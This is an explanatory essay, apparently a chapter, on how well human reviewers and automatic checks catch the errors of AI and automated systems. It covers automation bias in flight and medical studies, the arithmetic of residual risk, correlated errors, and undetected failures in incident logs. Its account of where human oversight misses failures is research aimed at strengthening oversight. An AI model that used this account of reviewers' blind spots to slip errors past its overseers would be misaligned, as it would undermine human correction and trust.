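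Many writers call over-reliance on a machine "automation bias". *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) includes in the term cases where people follow the system even though other information contradicts it. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured how often this happens. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They followed a moving target with a joystick and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an aid that was meant to announce each event and tell them what to do, but it failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right.

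| Events | Right responses with the aid | Right responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 comes from subtracting the other figures from the total. Skitka's discussion gives an accuracy of 65 per cent for the unannounced events, but only 59 per cent, or 3.6 out of 6, fits the total.)

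The aid improved the overall score by five events. But students who had it missed 41 per cent of the events it didn't announce, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. They also followed about two out of three wrong instructions, even though an accurate gauge or map was on the same screen. Acting alone, the aid would have got 88 events right, so the students supervising it added less than one correct response to its score.

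If people reacted the same way no matter how often the aid failed, the aid would do more harm than good once it failed on about one event in five. This estimate assumes that all events matter equally. An aid that handles routine events well but misses the dangerous ones could do more harm than good at a much lower failure rate.

On average, the students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. Yet those who felt that they could leave responsibility to the aid made more errors of both kinds. The rarity of unannounced events may also explain part of the result. Students had to spot an event for themselves every 40 seconds without the aid, but only about every 11 minutes with it. The experiment can't separate the effect of this rarity from the effect of relying on the aid.

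### Does a second person help?

Skitka tested whether a second observer helps by comparing 48 students who worked alone with 96 who worked in two-person crews. Both crew members had to monitor the display, but only the pilot pressed the buttons, and the co-pilot also had to solve multiplication problems. On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. They did no better than individuals on either measure.

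If each member of a pair independently missed about 31 per cent of the unannounced events, both would miss only about 10 per cent of them. With 48 crews of each kind, the study would probably have detected a difference that large. Two people at the same screen rely on the same aid, so both feel reassured when it gives no warning. Each may also make less effort because the other is watching the screen too, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment in which people made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes in groups of three as they did alone.

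The co-pilots' arithmetic must have taken some of their attention, so a second person with no other task might have helped. The participants were also students. A parallel NASA study with trained pilots found the same errors in two-person crews, but it did not include pilots working alone for comparison.

Skitka also tried different instructions. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's directions made no difference, and telling people that they must verify the directions made no clear difference. When the training explained the two kinds of error and how to avoid them, people followed 2.59 wrong directions instead of 3.84, but they missed as many unannounced events as before. This may be because a wrong direction prompts people to look at the gauge. When the aid is silent, nothing tells them when to check, so they have to keep checking all the time.

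### Doctors and computer advice

Medicine already relies on people to catch machines' errors. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before they take effect. But Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, warn that vigilance is an unreliable safeguard.

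In some of the early research, Alberdi, Povyakalo, Strigini and colleagues studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays). They found that people could read the same image differently when a mark was missing. According to *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020), experienced physicians in a 2004 study by Alberdi and colleagues failed to overrule wrong advice in 33 to 48 per cent of cases.

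That range overstates the harm the advice did, because physicians would have misread some of the same images without it. A tumour too faint for the software may also be too faint for a person, just as separately written programs fail on the same hard inputs. Comparing physicians' accuracy with and without advice is more informative. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* also describes a 2003 study that did this with electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Correct advice made physicians more accurate, but wrong advice made them far less accurate than they were on their own.

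Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether physicians notice when an AI system gets worse. They asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI recommendation for each. The paper calls all the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers described the AI as 96 per cent accurate, but they had edited its recommendations so that nine of the first ten were right, six of the second ten, five of the third and none of the last. For the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, which gave participants another clue that something was wrong.

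Participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, which means they overruled 58 per cent of them and accepted the other 42 per cent. In each of the last three blocks, they did worse with the AI than people did without it. Half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the recommendation, and the accuracy of those first answers didn't decline significantly.

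Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed.

Participants were not shown the right answer after each recording, so their main clue that the AI was failing was how often they disagreed with it. Someone who is right 80 per cent of the time unaided, and whose errors are unrelated to the AI's, would disagree with it on two or three of the first ten recordings and on eight of the last ten. For someone who is right 60 per cent of the time, the number would rise only from about four to six, which could easily be chance. A less skilled supervisor therefore gets a weaker signal that the machine is failing. Participants' confidence in their own first judgements also fell sooner than their trust in the AI, which suggests that some of them blamed themselves for the disagreements.

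Asking people to answer before they see the machine's answer is a common proposal for preserving independent judgement, but it didn't help in Schlicker and colleagues' study. In the last block, people who had answered first were right 52 per cent of the time after seeing the AI's recommendation, compared with 65 per cent for the others. The change in accuracy across the blocks differed significantly between the two groups. The gap in the last block alone is less than two standard errors, so it is only weak evidence that answering first does harm.

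Hospital staff might do better or worse than the participants in this laboratory study. The participants had no patient to examine and no other measurements, either of which might have exposed a wrong recommendation. But they weren't tired or rushed, and few real systems deteriorate as fast as this one, which went from 90 per cent right to always wrong within 40 cases. Schlicker and colleagues showed everyone the blocks in the same order, and they can't tell how much of the result in the last block came from the mismatched pictures.

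### Errors that nobody can see

In the flight and heart-sound experiments, participants had the evidence they needed to find the errors. The gauges were accurate, and anyone who could interpret a heart sound could replay it. The benefit agency's reviewer may have much less evidence, and the wrong refusal looks exactly like a correct one on her screen.

The problem is not inattention if the reviewer still couldn't find the mistake after being told which decision was wrong and given all day to find out why. She would need different information, which in the weekly earner's case means both the wage records and a correct statement of the rule. If she could find the mistake, then rest, fewer cases or a better alarm might have helped her catch it in the first place.

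Bainbridge warned that automatic control can also hide a failure from operators by compensating for it. Suppose a cooling pump gradually loses power and the controller opens a valve wider to keep the temperature steady. The temperature display stays normal for weeks. Once the valve is fully open, the controller can no longer compensate, and the temperature climbs quickly without the operator having had any earlier sign of trouble. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously and should monitor unusual movements in whatever they control.

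Supervisors can also lack information about how the machine reached its answer. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) cites a US Federation of State Medical Boards policy that holds physicians responsible for any harm from their use of AI, while accepting that they may be unable to explain precisely how the AI arrived at a recommendation.

Giving supervisors more information is not always enough for them to catch failures. Bainbridge suggests displaying the values a process should have beside the actual ones, but notes that operators won't watch the display if the computer rarely fails. And if the computer can calculate the right values, it can do the comparison itself. Extra information helps most when it comes from outside the system under review and the reviewer has a reason to look at it.

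### Where human review works

The best evidence for combining people with AI comes from medical screening. Khaberni's *الذكاء الاصطناعي في الطب.. مساعدة أم أخطاء جديدة؟*, an Arabic news article on AI in medicine, summarizes MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 105,000 women. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5 for conventional reading, without a significant increase in false positives, and cut radiologists' reading work by about 44 per cent. In a 2026 follow-up, sensitivity (the share of cancers that screening detects) was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without, so the share of cancers missed was about a quarter lower with AI.

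These are strong results from real clinics, where cancers are rare. They show that radiologists do better with AI than without it, though the two together still missed almost one cancer in five. The comparison was with conventional reading and not with AI alone, so we can't tell from it how much the radiologists add to the AI.

Results are similar for colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. Khaberni cites a review of 28 randomised trials with 23,861 participants. Doctors with AI support found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, about 20 per cent more often, and the rate of missed adenomas fell by about 55 per cent. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* mentions an analysis of 43 trials, which also found that doctors detect more polyps with AI.

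The doctor in these examples is already searching for the target, and the AI can mark a place for her to check. If the mark is false, she loses a few seconds. Khaberni attributes the good results to narrow tasks, clear data, outcomes that people can verify and clinical testing before adoption. The agency's reviewer receives a finished decision instead of searching for something herself, and she would have to redo the work the system was meant to save in order to verify it.

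Whether review helps also depends on how often the reviewer spoils a right decision. Let $e$ be the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, $h$ the probability that the reviewer corrects a wrong one, and $r$ the probability that she overturns a right one. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

$$eh > (1-e)\,r.$$

In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, the AI was right 90 per cent of the time and the participants who used it were right 81 per cent. They must therefore have rejected between 10 and 21 per cent of its correct recommendations, depending on how many wrong ones they corrected. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians often dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their first impressions and accept wrong ones that fit what they already believed. Critics of human review conclude that where AI is consistently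 better at a task, a reviewer only adds noise.

The condition gets harder to meet as the machine improves. At the agency, where one decision in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer who corrected every error would still add more errors than she removed if she wrongly overturned more than about one right decision in 1,000. She can stay below that limit if she overturns a decision only after working out the income from the records herself, but probably not if she goes by whether a refusal feels right. If wrong refusals do much more damage than wrong approvals, the agency can tolerate more mistaken reversals than this count allows.

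The critics' argument also assumes that the reviewer and the machine are doing the same task with the same information. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects to treating variation in human performance only as a liability, because few of the usual remedies in designing human work would succeed if people couldn't adapt. People can follow up something odd that nobody told them to check. In Wu's assistant system, most of the documented failures were found by a person reading the output.

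A reviewer can also get information the system never had. If the agency invites claimants to respond before a refusal takes effect, the weekly earner can phone to say her wages are the same every week, which would give the reviewer a reason to question the figure of 2,000.

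## How much risk remains when self-checks and human review are combined?

Suppose the benefit agency makes $N$ decisions and gets a share $p$ of them wrong. Its automatic checks have coverage $c$, and the reviewer detects a share $h$ of the escaped failures. If staff correct every error that the checks or the reviewer find, the expected number of wrong decisions that reach claimants is

$$R = N\,p\,(1-c)\,(1-h).$$

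The agency makes a million decisions in 20 months. If 1 per cent of them are wrong, that is 10,000 errors, and checks that catch 95 per cent of them leave 500. A reviewer who caught 80 per cent of those would leave 100, while one who caught 25 per cent would leave 375.

Both figures could describe the same reviewer. Suppose the agency tests her on a random sample of all its errors. She catches 83 per cent of the kinds that the automatic checks also catch, such as garbled wage records, and 25 per cent of the kinds that they miss, such as the five-payday refusals, which look normal. The first group makes up 95 per cent of the sample, so she scores 80 per cent overall. At work, the checks have already removed that group, so she catches only 25 per cent of the errors that reach her. The $h$ in the formula must therefore be measured only on failures that escape the checks.

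It also depends on how much she reads. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which deals with the review of AI answers, gives the error rate among answers released unread as

$$\pi\,\frac{1-r}{1-b},$$

where $\pi$ is the error rate before review, $b$ the share of answers reviewed and $r$ the share of errors that fall within it. If the agency's reviewer reads a random tenth of the unflagged decisions, $r$ equals $b$, and the error rate among the rest stays at about one in 2,000. If a risk score puts half of the errors into the tenth she reads, the rate falls to about one in 3,600. But she still catches only a quarter of the errors in front of her, so $h$ is 12.5 per cent and about 438 of the 500 errors reach claimants.

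The assumption that staff correct every flagged error matters even more. If they correct only 80 per cent of the 9,500 errors that the checks flag, 1,900 remain, about five times the 375 that both the checks and the reviewer miss. These 1,900 errors are not silent, because the checks flagged them, but they still reach claimants.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates this kind of review for the main US food-assistance programme. From October 2027, states whose payment errors amount to 6 per cent or more of benefits will have to pay part of the cost of those benefits, and 27 of the 49 simulated jurisdictions start at or above that threshold. The simulated AI flags 80 per cent of the errors that leave a trace in the case file, and staff correct 80 per cent of the real errors among the flags they check. If staff check every flag, 36 per cent of the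 traceable errors still remain. The AI flags none of the errors that leave no trace, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned.

Checking the AI's flags brought 19 of the 27 jurisdictions below the line. When staff also searched unflagged cases, starting with those that a statistical model rated riskiest, the number rose to 26. The exception was Washington, D.C., which needed to cut the dollar value of its errors by 57 per cent but cut it by 55, partly because staff in the simulation didn't look for other errors in flagged cases. The result for AI flags alone depended most on which kinds of error the AI could detect, with the number of successful jurisdictions ranging from 14 to 27. The two rates of 80 per cent are assumptions, and Chohlas-Wood considers it an open question whether AI can find such errors reliably enough. The data also cover only households that receive benefits,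 so they exclude wrongly refused claimants like the weekly earner.

### Small losses and rare disasters

The US programme counts errors in dollars, while the formula counts decisions. The difference can be large. Of the 375 remaining errors, suppose 370 underpay someone by 20 and five refuse a benefit worth 1,000. A new check that removed all 370 small errors would look nearly perfect by count, but 40 per cent of the lost money would still be lost. To include severity, the agency can give each class of error $i$ its own rates and an average loss $s_i$:

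$$\text{expected loss} = N\sum_i p_i\,(1-c_i)(1-h_i)\,s_i.$$

Two agencies can expect the same number of wrong decisions but face very different risks. One might expect 100 because its staff and systems make about 100 unrelated slips. Another might expect 100 because there is a one in 1,000 chance that a faulty update will refuse 100,000 people at once. If each error causes the same loss, the expected loss is also the same. But the second agency will almost certainly have a clean record unless the update fails, in which case 100,000 households will go without money while the agency receives more appeals than its caseworkers can handle.

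Serious errors therefore need their own limit, like the FAA's limits for catastrophic failures. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) recommends that hospitals using language models as a second opinion set a separate, tighter limit on how often the doctor and the model are both wrong in cases where a mistake could do serious harm.

### A person and a machine as a redundant pair

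As with Littlewood and Miller's pairs of programs, the share of errors that both the check and the reviewer miss is the product of their average miss rates plus a covariance. The averages are 0.05 and 0.20, so their product accounts for 100 of the 10,000 errors. The covariance accounts for the other 275 that both miss, because the errors that the check misses are also hard for the reviewer. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) calls this covariance the "excess joint error".

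Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied the difficulty model to breast screening, where software marks areas of a mammogram and a reader decides whether to recall the patient. They began with a model in which the reader and the software search the image separately, so that a suspicious area goes unnoticed only if both miss it. The reader may still notice the area and wrongly judge it harmless. But they doubted that readers search and judge in separate steps, or that the marks leave a reader's own search unaffected.

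Their second model lets the reader's performance depend on what the software did. Let $M(x)$ be the probability that the software fails to mark a cancer of type $x$. The reader misses the cancer with probability $H_s(x)$ if the software has marked it and $H_f(x)$ if it hasn't. The difference, $t(x) = H_f(x) - H_s(x)$, measures how closely the reader's success follows the software's. The probability that the patient goes home with an undetected cancer is then

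$$P = E[H_s] + E[M]\,E[t] + \operatorname{Cov}(M,t).$$

Strigini and colleagues illustrate the model with invented figures of a realistic size.

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cancers in practice | 90% | 10% |
| Software fails to mark the cancer | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses it although the software marked it | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses it when the software didn't mark it | 18% | 90% |

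With these figures, readers miss 18.9 per cent of cancers. Making the software ten times better on easy cancers reduces this only to 18.7 per cent, because readers find almost as many of them without the software's marks. The same improvement on difficult cancers, which are much rarer, reduces it to 17.1 per cent. With perfect software, readers would still miss 16.6 per cent, because they dismiss some of the cancers it marks.

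The software's misses therefore add 2.3 percentage points to a floor of 16.6. Multiplying the averages would predict 0.9 points, and the covariance accounts for the other 1.4. A developer who tested the software and the readers separately and multiplied the results would underestimate the harm from the software's misses by a factor of about 2.5.

As Strigini and colleagues point out, $t$ can be high even if the software doesn't influence the reader. The "difficult" group may contain some cancers that the software and the reader both usually find, and others that both usually miss. The model also predicts the effect of better software only if readers go on behaving as before. They might become less attentive if they notice the improvement, although cancers are so rare in screening that they may never notice it.

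A hospital can measure how much doctors' errors overlap with the model's by having both assess the same cases without access to each other's answers. In an invented example from Amoei and colleagues, only the doctor is wrong on 8 per cent of 1,000 cases, only the model on 6 per cent, and both on 1.5 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.71 per cent, so the overlap is about twice as large as that. The model exposes 84 per cent of the doctor's errors, although it is right on 92.5 per cent of all cases.

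A thousand cases are too few to show that the overlap in errors is small. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if the two are wrong together more than 1.2 times as often as independence predicts. At their error rates, a pair with independent errors would clearly pass that test in only 3 per cent of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60 per cent of audits with 20,000.

### When a better check leaves more errors

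If the agency raises the coverage of its checks from 90 to 95 per cent, the number of escaped failures falls from 1,000 to 500. A reviewer who caught 60 per cent of the 1,000 left 400. She leaves the same number if she now catches only 20 per cent of the 500, and any lower rate makes the agency's decisions worse than they were before the improvement. In general, coverage of $c'$ instead of $c$ helps only if the new human detection rate $h'$ satisfies

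$$h' > 1 - \frac{1-c}{1-c'}\,(1-h).$$

| Reviewer's detection rate before | Break-even, coverage 90% to 95% | Break-even, coverage 90% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 50% |
| 80% | 60% | none |
| 60% | 20% | none |
| 40% | none | none |

"None" means that the agency gains even if the reviewer stops catching anything. Better self-checks are most likely to increase the overall risk when the improvement is small and the reviewer was very good. If the reviewer used to catch 95 per cent of the failures that escaped the self-checks, a drop to 90 per cent cancels the benefit of halving the number that escape.

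Her detection rate can fall without any change in her behaviour. If the better check finds 500 more errors, all of them among the 600 that she used to catch, she can recognise only 100 of the 500 that still reach her, and her rate drops to 20 per cent. The agency has paid for a check that duplicates her work, but no more errors get through than before. Her rate can fall below this break-even point only if she starts missing errors that she would previously have caught, so a lower rate is evidence that her own work has deteriorated.

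Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, give an economic reason why this could happen. In their theoretical model, a worker with limited time can either put more effort into each project or complete more projects. If she judges the AI's ability correctly, a better AI always improves the combined result, because the time she saves on one project goes into others. If she overrates it, she cuts her effort too much, and over some range a better AI makes the combined result worse. Underrating it only slows the improvement. The model identifies a possible mechanism but doesn't measure how often it occurs. Qi and Wang also cite Bastani and Cachon, who found in a similar analysis that more reliable AI can make it harder to give people an incentive to stay vigilant.

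Skill can decline too, and a good check can hide the loss. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models detection as a test that combines baseline evidence $I_0$, the contribution of human skill $K$ and the contribution of an automatic checker $G$. At a fixed false-alarm rate, the probability of missing an error is

$$\Phi\!\left(a - b\sqrt{I_0 + K + G}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $a$ sets the false-alarm rate and $b$ is the size of the error. (The original splits $K$ into skill and the number of inspection steps.)

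With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, $b = 1$, $I_0 = 1$ and $K = G = 8$, the staff and the checker together miss 0.7 per cent of errors, and the staff alone miss 9 per cent when the checker fails. If the agency doubles $G$ to 16 and its staff gradually lose all their skill, $K + G$ is unchanged and the two together still miss 0.7 per cent. But when the checker fails, the staff now miss 74 per cent. The agency's everyday results would not have revealed the decline, just as a redundant system's output does not reveal a failed spare.

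### Sagan and the problem of too many guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at US nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned that this could make the facilities less secure. He described three ways that adding people can reduce security, and his argument applies to any organisation that responds to a danger by adding people.

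One is common-mode error, his term for what engineers call common-cause failure. Each new guard increases the chance that an insider is working for the attackers. Another is social shirking, in which each guard makes less effort because others are there. The last is overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take more risks. At the benefit agency, the reviewer might relax because two systems have already agreed, and managers might respond to the better checks by giving her twice as many cases.

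Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that whether extra guards help depends on the size of these effects, on which there are no public data. In Sagan's numerical example of shirking, one guard is 75 per cent effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn replaced the subtraction with multiplication. The table shows the probability that at least one guard does the job.

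| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition multiplies by 0.85 | Each addition multiplies by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second guard helps in all three versions, but under Sagan's assumption the third does slight harm and the sixth makes the whole force useless. Bunn considers the multiplied version more plausible, since many facilities employ large guard forces and the people who run them evidently don't believe that a handful of guards make one another useless. He adds that having more guards can also make them more effective. Guards at some US plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might stand and fight.

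Ghaffarzadegan's (2008) simulation in *How a System Backfires* partly supports Sagan. Adding guards made security worse through infiltration, because the organisation's capacity to supervise them didn't grow with their number. Shirking wasted resources and worsened infiltration. Overcompensation alone did not make security backfire, but it left the system more exposed to infiltrators. Because the simulation assumes Sagan's mechanisms, it can show their consequences but not their strength in practice.

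It is also unclear in theory whether shirking outweighs the benefit of an extra person. In the model in *Redundancy and Reliability*, adding a team member always reduces everyone else's effort. The team still becomes more reliable if a 1 per cent rise in a member's chance of failing cuts the marginal cost of monitoring by more than 1 per cent, because people then relax only a little before further effort becomes worthwhile again.

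Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, mentions NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had reviewed it. He suspects that nobody noticed partly because there were so many reviewers. But nobody knows whether ten reviewers would have caught the error, and if all the reviewers looked at the same drawings, that common cause would explain the failure just as well.

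Experiments give better evidence that people relax. In Skitka's flight simulations, students with an aid missed many times more of the unannounced events than students without one. At the agency, merely doubling the reviewer's miss rate would cancel the move from 90 to 95 per cent coverage. Skitka's results show that detection can fall far enough to matter, but they compare having an aid with having none, so they don't show that a small improvement in an existing check would cause such a fall. Training may not prevent the problem. Amoei and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which wrong advice from a language model lowered doctors' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, despite 20 hours of training in using AI.

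Averages can also hide the harm a computer aid does to particular readers' decisions or in particular cases. The usual ways of assessing these aids may miss such effects, so Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, developed a method for finding them and applied it to readings of 180 mammograms by 50 professionals.

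### An imperfect AI as the second layer

In most of these examples a person checks a machine, but an AI can also check human work. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that this can make the work safer even if the AI would be unsafe on its own. He was responding to Zhou and colleagues, who tested models on laboratory safety and judged current ones unfit for use in laboratories because none identified more than 70 per cent of hazards. Radpour objects that people also miss hazards, because they are tired or concentrating on something else, and that a model doesn't get tired.

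Radpour calculates that if a researcher spots 80 per cent of hazards and an AI spots 70 per cent, both miss only 6 per cent. If the researcher is tired on a night shift and spots 50 per cent, the figure is 15 per cent. This is the residual-risk formula with the roles exchanged. The person's misses are the escaped failures, and the AI's detection rate replaces $h$. However, the 70 per cent is the AI's rate on all hazards. Radpour's calculation assumes that the AI also spots 70 per cent of the hazards that people miss, although he accepts that errors can become correlated when people defer to the AI.

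*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) provides some evidence on the size of the overlap, though from a different task. It compared how people and four AI models judged 999 images in a study of synthetic legal evidence. The models tended to be right and wrong on the same images, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.84 between them, while the correlation between people and any one model was only 0.26 to 0.34. A person and a model were therefore a more diverse pair than two models, but their errors weren't independent.

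With a correlation of $\rho$, the share of hazards that both miss is

$$m_1m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}.$$

For $m_1 = 0.2$, $m_2 = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.3$, the researcher and the AI both miss 11.5 per cent of errors, almost twice Radpour's figure. The AI catches about 43 per cent of what the researcher misses instead of 70, but the combined miss rate is still well below the 20 per cent that the researcher misses alone. Radpour also cites clinical research in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 per cent of cases, a drop of about 45 per cent.

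The gain from adding the self-check depends on the researcher continuing to look for hazards herself and acting on the warnings. If the errors were independent, her detection rate could fall from 80 to 33 per cent before the pair did worse than she used to do alone. With a correlation of 0.3, it could fall only to about 56 per cent. If she still finds 80 per cent herself but ignores half the warnings, the pair misses about 16 per cent of hazards at that same correlation.

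An AI auditor that sees the person's answer first may repeat it. Amoei and colleagues describe a trial in which a language model and a doctor each listed possible diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, the model reproduced all of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it answered second and 3 per cent when it answered first. To keep the advantage that Radpour describes, the AI would have to examine the laboratory plan without seeing the researcher's list of hazards.

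Radpour treats false alarms as only an inconvenience. That is reasonable when the alternative is an explosion, but a detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate. A device that sounded at random for 70 per cent of all plans would also detect about 70 per cent of the dangerous ones.

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) quotes a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. In one of its examples, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the team 69 per cent. Adding a person to the AI therefore raised the error rate from 27 to 31 per cent, while adding the AI to the person, as Radpour proposes, cut it from 45 to 31 per cent. If their errors had been independent and the team had always settled disagreements correctly, the rate would have fallen to 12 per cent.

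## How can undetected failures be counted?

To use the residual-risk formula, the benefit agency has to know how often its system is wrong and how many errors get past its checks and reviewer, but its records contain only the errors that somebody found.

### What incident logs leave out

An incident log includes a silent failure only after it is detected. Wu's 22 incidents date from 9 April to 2 June 2026. Each reached the running system, stayed hidden for a time while the automatic indicators looked normal, and ended in a full investigation. Failures still undetected when the study closed are missing, so Wu warns that the recorded detection delays of 13 hours to 60 days are cut off at the upper end and that "the true tail is unknown". The system had been in service only since early March, so no recorded delay could have been much longer than three months.

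Many failures can be hidden at once even if new ones are rare. When they appear at a steady rate, the average number hidden is that rate multiplied by the average time each stays hidden. If the agency's system develops two silent faults a month and each stays hidden for six months, 12 are hidden at any moment. The agency can't work out the six-month figure from its log, because the faults that stay hidden longest are the least likely to be recorded there.

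The length of a log also depends on how hard people look for failures. Wu spent 30 minutes a week reading the system's output as a user would, and kept finding failures that the automatic checks had missed. Without that habit, the log would probably have been shorter and the system worse. Even a deliberate search can miss a failure. During the 60-day backup failure, the operating system was blocking the diagnostic tools as well as the backup, so the tools returned nothing, and this was recorded as normal during the investigation.

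A team that builds its checks from its incident log gets better at catching repeats of failures it has already found. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand could not have fully caught any of them. In 12 cases, the failure involved something nobody had thought to check. The checks added afterwards would prevent 13 of the 15 from happening again.

Collections of public incidents have the same gap. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, gathered AI failures from court documents, regulatory filings and published investigations, and classed 53 per cent of the 36 verifiable ones as silent. That percentage can't be applied to failures in general, because the sample has no failures that are still undetected, and few obvious failures fixed the same day would have reached a court or a regulator.

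### Failures without complaints

Operators also commonly count failures by counting complaints. In *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, Potts and Sudhof estimated how much such a count would miss, using 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 labelled 62,557 of them as failures. In 79 per cent of these the user gave no visible sign of a problem, in 12 per cent the user visibly reacted, and in 9 per cent the user reacted to some problems but not to others. An operator who counted every conversation with a visible reaction would find about one in five of these failures.

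Some of those users may have noticed the failure and left. In the most common pattern, the conversation ended with the request unresolved and no complaint. In 63 per cent of all the conversations, the user sent only one message, so there was no later message in which to object. In the longer conversations, 50 per cent of failures were invisible.

The labels are uncertain. Potts and Sudhof read samples by hand to define the categories, but they report no comparison of the final labels with ground truth. They say checking a single conversation thoroughly can take extensive research. The model may have missed factual errors, and may have counted conversations as failures when satisfied users left without comment.

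To check whether the results were out of date, Potts and Sudhof had four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. The labelled failure rate fell from 41.7 per cent for the original answers to under 10 per cent for the newer models. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, but this was almost inevitable because no user saw the new answers.

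The failure rate probably did fall, but the size of the drop is doubtful. Potts and Sudhof think Claude Opus 4.6 could reliably spot failures in the old answers because it was much more capable than the models that wrote them. It had no such advantage over the models that wrote the new answers, and it wrote some of those answers itself.

### Alerts that stopped appearing

People don't report a missing warning if they didn't know they should have received it. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated alerts in the patient records of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One alert reminded doctors to order a yearly thyroid test for anyone who had spent at least a year on amiodarone, a heart drug that can disturb the thyroid.

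In November 2009, amiodarone's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the alert. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so their alerts continued. New patients wouldn't have needed an alert for a year. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as existing patients came off the drug and new ones started it. In February 2013, one of the researchers chose this alert as an example while demonstrating the system, and it didn't appear.

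The team then plotted the daily count of each of the hospital's 201 active alerts, and one graph stood out immediately. A reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011, after 850 days, while the reminders for other ages continued as usual. Someone had added conditions on sex and smoking status to the rule, apparently by accident, and left their values blank, so no child could meet them. Someone later removed the conditions. The hospital's change log contained neither edit, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened.

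Wright and colleagues estimated how many alerts were missing by fitting a trend, adjusted for weekends, to the days when each alert was working and comparing the trend's prediction with the actual count. The thyroid alert had appeared 23,519 times instead of about 33,293. The lead reminder had appeared about 176,700 fewer times than predicted. Fewer patients than that went without a reminder, because the same alert can appear several times for one patient.

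Two other malfunctions in the study produced too many alerts, and users reported them almost at once. In one, an alert recommended a mammogram for a healthy two-month-old boy. Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, who oversee clinical software. Twenty-seven had experienced malfunctions and 24 had learned of them from users, but only six had found any by reviewing reports on alert performance. The sample wasn't representative, and the survey probably understates missing alerts because users seldom report them. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) later found similar patterns in other organisations and record systems.

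Plotting output over time reveals a failure only if the system once worked correctly, because a rule that was wrong from its first day never causes a drop. A small change can also be hard to see in a large total. If the agency normally refuses 10,000 claims a month, 200 extra refusals in a month with five paydays would be easy to overlook, but they would be obvious in a graph of refusals for weekly earners alone.

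### Random audits

In an audit, staff draw cases at random, work out the right answer to each from the original records, and count the mistakes. This method doesn't depend on a change in the output.

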